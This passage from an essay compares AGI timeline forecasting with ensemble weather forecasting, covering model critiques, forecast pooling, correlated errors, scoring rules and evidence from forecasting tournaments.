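This never exceeds 45 months, however large n is. A computational physicist who worked through the code in 2025 pointed out that on this curve the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whatever the starting horizon and target. A target of ten years of working time is about 16 doublings away, and the curve reaches it in 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each but take eight months on this curve. When another reader tried that change in the whole simulation, the median date for the superhuman coder still came out at 2035.

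The simulation sampled many other quantities but held the 10% and the 15 minutes fixed in every run. The sampling missed the variations that mattered most, as the random noise in early weather ensembles did.

Three arguments supported an accelerating curve. For people, moving from one-month to two-month tasks seems to take less new skill than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. METR's trend had also sped up in 2024. Finally, the AI Futures Project reasons that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend must eventually shoot upwards. The physicist replied that AI learns from examples, which are scarcer for year-long projects than for hour-long ones, and that a recent speed-up could equally mean a faster steady rate or a temporary bump. The infinite-horizon argument seems sound to me, but it doesn't establish when the trend would shoot upwards,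 and the curve was used to supply that date.

Lifland conceded that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low, called the accelerating curve a crude implementation, and agreed to make several changes, but still defended giving acceleration a substantial probability. In a forum exchange about the same model, a critic complained that its parameters came from intuition, and compared it to a climate model in which the effect of carbon explodes in 2028 because of a hunch about Jupiter. The critic wanted the team to run and publish perturbation tests, which change an assumption and show how far the result moves. Lifland answered that climate is more amenable to grounded quantitative modelling than AGI is, that experts dispute parameter values even there, and that a more rigorous version would have taken much longer and probably reached similar conclusions. AGI is indeed harder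 to model than climate, but that makes the tests more necessary, because readers need to know how much the result depends on parameters that data cannot settle.

The team's own revision shows how large structural error can be. With Lifland's median parameters, the old model's accelerating curve put a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the December 2025 model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about one of those five years to new parameter estimates and another to slower projected growth in computing power and staff. The other three came from changes to the model itself. The old version left out diminishing returns to software research and the computing power that experiments need, and it overstated how much AI would speed up research along the way, partly because of a bug.

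Lifland now adjusts the model's forecast by hand, mainly to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model. In December 2025, the new model's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030 with Lifland's parameters, while Lifland's own forecast was mid-2032.

### Why combining models helps

Another way to deal with structural error is to use several models, as some weather forecasters do. Climate scientists likewise compare models from research groups around the world. For squared error, the benefit follows from an identity that Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, take from earlier work on neural networks. If forecasters give probabilities pi with average p̄, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

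(p̄ − y)² = average of (pi − y)² − average of (pi − p̄)².

Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 60% and 90%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. Each forecast is 0.15 from the mean of 75%, so the variance between them is 0.0225. Subtracting this from the average error gives the pooled forecast's error, 0.0625. The pooled error can never exceed the forecasters' average error, though here it is larger than the better forecaster's. If both had said 75%, pooling would not have reduced the error.

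A British weather trial shows that the benefit of blending depends on which forecasts are combined. In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) combined temperature forecasts from the Met Office's physics-based UK ensemble and ECMWF's neural network ensemble, giving 80% of the weight to whichever was more accurate at each lead time. The Met Office ensemble was more accurate until day five, yet the blend beat both at every lead time. Blending the Met Office ensemble with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble also worked well. Blending the two ECMWF ensembles worked less well because their forecasts were not very diverse. Part of the reason may be that the neural network's members start from the physics-based ensemble's perturbed states, even though the two systems compute the weather in completely different ways.

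Aitchison and colleagues found the same pattern among AI forecasters. They gave five AI models 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among them, with at most three from any one model. The best team took two forecasts from a model that the researchers had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was third in accuracy on its own, but excluding it lowered the team's score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the remaining models made nearly the same predictions. The researchers chose and scored the best team on the same questions and gave no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the sizes of the gaps.

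### Counting forecasts that share errors

A simple formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of a larger pool. Suppose n forecasts have errors that average zero, each with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

The average of m independent forecasts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasts:

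m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 5 forecasts | 10 forecasts | 100 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Ten forecasts with a correlation of ρ = 0.6 are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and adding more with the same correlation would never raise that number above 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If each forecast of a date is typically off by ten years, averaging ten of them reduces the error to eight years, compared with about three if they were independent. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the forecasts share.

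Nobody can measure ρ for AI timelines until some of the dates have passed, so 0.6 is only an illustration. But there are good reasons to think ρ is well above zero. In Epoch AI's list of ten forecasts, Ajeya Cotra appears both as the author of the biological anchors model and as a forecaster who uses it, and Holden Karnofsky's forecast draws on several of the listed models. Neither of Epoch's two pools counts Cotra twice, but the judgments are not an independent check on the models. If the biological anchors model is wrong about how much computing power transformative AI needs, the error can affect both pools.

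Later models also build on earlier ones. According to the AI Futures Project, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE both use the biological anchors method to estimate the training requirement for AGI. Climate scientists face the same problem when one group borrows another's code, because a fault in that code will show up in both models. Agreement between models is good evidence only if they would probably have disagreed had they been wrong.

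Kwa's model for METR is a partly independent check on the AI Futures Model. It has eight parameters and assumes that AI never fully automates AI research and that growth has no built-in acceleration. It also doesn't model research taste separately. Its median date for 99% automation of AI research is still 2032, so a date in the early 2030s does not depend on the more aggressive assumptions. The comparison can't test assumptions the two models share. Kwa describes the inputs as "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around", and the projected growth in computing power after 2030 approximates the AI Futures Model's projection.

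The August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model contains a small multi-model ensemble. It estimates the capability needed for an Automated Coder in three ways (from time horizons, coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue) and combines the results in a weighted mixture. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo, who had guessed the parameters without working out what they implied, took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

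The three trends use different data, which gives them some independence. But the same person chose the parameters for all three, and they share the rest of the model, including its projections of computing power and staff. Several of the parameter guesses also left room for adjustment. For example, Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the team expected a slowdown and used a current rate of fivefold to sevenfold growth a year. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before setting the uplift parameters.

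### Dates that depend on one another

An ensemble can forecast each quantity well and still misrepresent how the quantities vary together. In *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, Howard and Barnes (2026) trained a diffusion model to forecast weekly sea levels at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, two to twelve weeks ahead. They drew 500 members for each of 184 starting dates between 2022 and 2025. The forecasts beat random draws from past records for the same time of year at every gauge, but did worse than those draws on a score that measures how the gauges vary together. The largest fault was at Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, where the network overstated an already very strong correlation between the two sea levels.

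Howard and Barnes repeated the test on 40 linked equations that Lorenz devised as a toy atmosphere. They used training records equivalent to between eight months and 170 years of weather, and the gap between the two kinds of skill remained at every length. An ensemble that ran the true equations from perturbed starting states, with its spread matched to the network's, had almost no gap. These were small networks, so the result may not hold for the large weather-forecasting systems described earlier, but it shows that checking one place at a time can miss the fault.

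Timeline forecasts have the same problem with pairs of dates. In the December 2025 model, with Lifland's parameters, 17% of all runs had research accelerating at least as sharply after full automation as the old *AI 2027* model predicted. Among runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, the figure was 35%. Part of the link comes from correlations the AI Futures Project put in by hand between how fast AI improves at coding and how fast its research taste improves. Kokotajlo doubts that early arrival and fast acceleration go together, because AI that arrived later would have far more computing power to use. Both views are compatible with the same median date for an Automated Coder, but they imply different lengths of time between that date and superintelligence.

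## Whether a combined forecast can be checked

Weather forecasters can settle most of their disagreements by waiting a few days. They issue forecasts daily and record what happens, so within a year they have hundreds of cases at each lead time. People who trust a 35% chance of rain are relying on that record. AI timeline forecasts have no comparable record yet.

### Checks on a weather ensemble

A useful forecast has to beat the free alternatives. One is persistence, which predicts that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. Another is climatology, the long-run record for the place and time of year. If rain has fallen in a city on 30% of past December days, climatology gives every December day a 30% chance of rain. Forecasters measure the advantage over such a baseline as

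skill = 1 − (forecast's average error) / (baseline's average error),

which is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that only matches the baseline and negative for one that does worse.

To test calibration, forecasters collect all the days on which the ensemble gave a 30% chance of rain and count how many were wet. If 90 of 200 such days were wet, the observed frequency is 45%. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap, because the standard error for a true 30% over 200 independent days is about 3 percentage points. A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against forecast probability, and a calibrated ensemble's points lie along the diagonal. Climatology, which always forecasts the long-run average for the time of year, also passes this test, although it never distinguishes one December day from another. Forecasters therefore also check how far the ensemble's probabilities move away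 from the long-run average.

A rank histogram tests the whole range of a quantity such as temperature. Sorting 51 members from coldest to warmest leaves 52 gaps for the outcome to fall into, counting the open-ended ones below the coldest member and above the warmest. If the outcome behaves like one more draw from the ensemble's distribution, every gap is equally likely, so the outcome should fall outside the ensemble in about 2 cases out of 52, or 4%. Forecasters count the outcomes in each gap over many days. Too many in the outermost gaps mean the spread is too small, and too many in the middle mean it is too large. An ensemble that is too narrow in winter and too wide in summer can produce a nearly flat histogram over the year, so forecasters also look at the seasons separately.

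The ensemble's spread should also match its error. For a calibrated ensemble of n members, the average squared error of the ensemble mean is (1 + 1/n) times the average variance of the members, so with 51 members the two are within 2% of each other. Forecasters want this to hold separately for days with a large spread and days with a small spread, because an ensemble with the same spread every day could match the error on average and still give no warning of a storm like the one in October 1987.

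The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which ECMWF used to train its neural network, covers accuracy and spread in one number, and lower is better. It works for dates too. Take an ensemble with members at 2030, 2035 and 2060, and suppose the event happens in 2033. The members miss by 3, 2 and 27 years, which average 10.67. The second part of the score compares every member with all three members, itself included, which makes nine distances. The three pairs are 5, 25 and 30 years apart and each counts twice, so the distances add up to 120 and average 13.33. Half of that is 6.67, and the score is

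10.67 − 6.67 = 4.0 years.

A single forecast of 2037 would also score 4.0 years, because with one member the CRPS is the size of the miss. An ensemble of 2032, 2033 and 2034 would score about 0.2, whether its author had excellent reasons for such a narrow range or was lucky. If the event had come in 2060, the narrow ensemble would have scored 26.6 years and the wide one 11.7.

Calibration concerns how often forecasts come true, so one outcome cannot establish it, and even twenty may be too few. A 51-member ensemble whose range misses the outcome 10% of the time, instead of the 4% expected if it were calibrated, still has a 12% chance of no misses in twenty independent cases.

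### Learning from past errors

Early ensembles were often too narrow. Better perturbations fixed part of the problem, but forecasters can also correct an ensemble after it has run. Suppose that over past winters the ensemble mean was 1°C too warm on average, and that without this bias its typical error was 3°C, while the typical spread was only 2°C. Forecasters would subtract 1°C from every member, then multiply each member's distance from the new mean by 1.5. Members at 4, 6 and 8°C would become 2, 5 and 8°C.

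Forecasters can choose weights the same way. They try different weights on past cases, keep the ones with the best average score, and test them on cases they held back. The British blending trial also based its weights on past accuracy. All such corrections assume that future errors will resemble past ones, so when a centre changes its model, it runs the new version on past weather to get a new set of errors.

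Epoch AI's staff had no past errors to consult when they weighted their five models. They disagreed widely, and there is no record they could use to check who was closer.

### What RAND found missing

The 2026 RAND report by Sarma and colleagues treats the difficulty of checking forecasts as the central weakness of the field. AGI has not arrived, so nobody can score a forecast of its date. A persistence forecast, which assumes tomorrow will be like today, gives no useful comparison either, since the prediction that AGI will not arrive tomorrow has been right every day so far. Sarma and colleagues find AGI forecasting closer to early climate projection or pandemic planning than to weather forecasting, because the events are too rare to provide regular feedback. They also say that experts in AI and experts in forecasting bring different skills, and that there is no evidence on how to weight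 them against each other.

Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of the RAND report, while human researchers directed the work, checked facts, and reviewed and revised the text. The report's main points about the lack of validation follow from the fact that AGI has not happened, so they depend little on who wrote the report.

According to RAND, independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models, find coding errors or test other assumptions. But the physicist who critiqued the *AI 2027* timeline model in 2025 did much of this, and its makers changed the model in response. The physicist did this work as a volunteer, whereas weather centres check their forecasts routinely.

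RAND's argument is weaker when it draws confidence from the fact that surveys, prediction platforms and computing-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. It calls these methods independent and rates the shift as a highly robust signal, but elsewhere it warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can give them the same errors. The shift shows that many people changed their minds after seeing the same AI systems, but it is much weaker evidence that they changed them by the right amount.

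### Dates that pass

Some AGI forecasts have already been tested in a limited sense, because some of the dates they considered possible have passed without AGI. This test greatly reduces the weight only of models that were confident AGI would arrive early. Suppose two models start with equal weight, and one gave a 10% chance that AGI would have arrived by today while the other gave 0%. The first gave a probability of 0.9 to what happened and the second gave 1. By Bayes' rule, the first model loses a tenth of its weight relative to the second, which leaves them at 47% and 53%. If the first model had given 90% instead of 10%, its weight would have fallen to 9%.

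Epoch's five models show how slowly outcomes change the weights in a combined forecast. If 2030 ends without transformative AI, the weight on the biological anchors model, which gave an 8% chance of arrival by then, drops from 50% to 49%. Arrival by 2030 would be more informative, but it would raise that weight to only 63%, because all five models gave arrival by then a low probability.

RAND cites an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 older predictions about AI, in which the experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had failed. Most of the predictions were informal and vague about what would count as success. They are a good reason to doubt that expertise alone produces accurate dates, but they don't show which of today's models to prefer.

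### Scoring nearer questions

Forecasters can build a record faster on questions that resolve within a few years. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on standard tests. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13% by mid-2022, but the actual score was about 50%. In a second round ending in mid-2023, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd did well, while forecasters without a background in AI again underestimated the scores.

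A larger exercise began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 that have resolved. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached it in July 2025, and superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance. The same people overestimated green technology, expecting machines to be removing many times more carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than they were.

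Individual forecasters in that tournament beat neither persistence, which here means predicting no change, nor a rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favours both rules. Pooling the forecasts helped, as it does with weather. Taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat persistence, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

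A persistence forecast is much easier to beat when a quantity is rising fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the results with the median forecasts of 421 people, made around the start of that year.

| Measure | When asked | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
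| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

Persistence would have been further off on every row, even using the scores of OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared while people were still answering and had already scored 24% on FrontierMath. The forecasters did worst on revenue. Many had assumed it would double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold.

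The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and put the date at 2050 if that happens. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The panel also forecast the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, and METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

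Results like this led one panel member to write *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd reports having forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

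The size of these misses is hard to explain away, but a selection effect exaggerates the pattern. When questions ask when something will happen, those about events that happen early resolve first. If 100 perfectly calibrated forecasts each have a median of 2050, a few of the events will have happened by 2026, all long before the median. Scoring only those would make the forecasts look far too late. A fair test must also include events that people expected by now but that have not occurred. Questions with a fixed date avoid the problem, as long as nobody scores them before that date.

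Some forecasts have also been too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's numerical predictions with events and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. They then adjusted the scenario's dates, much as a weather centre corrects for past errors. At 65% of the pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of falling within 2027. They did not simply adopt those dates, because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future. A weather centre would likewise have to guess at the right correction if it knew its errors were about to change.

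### Does the skill transfer?

AI programs now make many scored forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier the gap was 20 points. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the larger ensemble did worse. Weather centres can add members freely because each comes from an equally good model, but most of the extra bots were weaker.

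Those questions resolved within months and covered many topics. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, with horizons from hours to years. Pooled forecasts generally matched how often events happened, although they were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects. AI may also be hard to forecast. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail, and notes that earlier in the summer top forecasters had given AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem in 2026.

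The direct evidence on whether short-run accuracy carries over to long-run forecasts is discouraging. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. In the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to surpass humans at everything by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. A near-term record can help choose between two timelines only if they imply different near-term results, and often they don't. Epoch AI points out that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree less about how fast test scores will rise than about what the scores mean for AGI.

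Better-chosen questions could distinguish between some timeline forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's simple model, U is the factor by which AI speeds up coding. With Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time for U − 1, U would rise from 2 in August 2026 to about 6.3 a year later. With a ten-month doubling time, it would reach only 3.3. A careful measurement of U in August 2027 could therefore distinguish between these two forecasts. The predicted date also depends on whether AI that speeds up engineers twentyfold can replace them, which this measurement could not show.

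Other parts of a timeline may be harder to test. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that forecasters with good records on AI earned them by predicting technical trends, while what happens next will depend increasingly on politics and the economy. In Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, most of the technical predictions held up and most of the political ones did not.

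### Forecasts that change the date

A weather forecast does not change the weather. The Dutch railway can cancel trains because of a 12% chance of snow without affecting whether it snows, so forecasters can still score the 12%. A published AI timeline, however, can affect the date it predicts. Sarma and colleagues describe how an early date can attract money and talent and so bring AGI forward, while a late one can discourage investment. An early date can also prompt regulation that delays AGI.

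Their example is Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly chips were improving. The semiconductor industry then planned around the trend, which helped make it come true. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace.

A forecast that influences policy is hard to judge even after the outcome is known. Suppose a widely believed forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030 leads governments to restrict the training of large models, and AGI arrives in 2036. The forecast may have been six years too early, or AGI might have arrived in 2030 without the restrictions. Forecasters can reduce this ambiguity by giving a separate date for each possible policy, which RAND recommends because such forecasts are more useful to policymakers. But only the date for the policy that governments adopt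 can be scored.

The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this problem using the strategy game *Freeciv*. Its researchers can repeatedly reload a saved game, change one decision, play on, and compare the results with what an AI forecaster predicted for each choice. This can test whether the forecaster handles conditional questions well in general, though it can't supply the missing outcomes for AGI.
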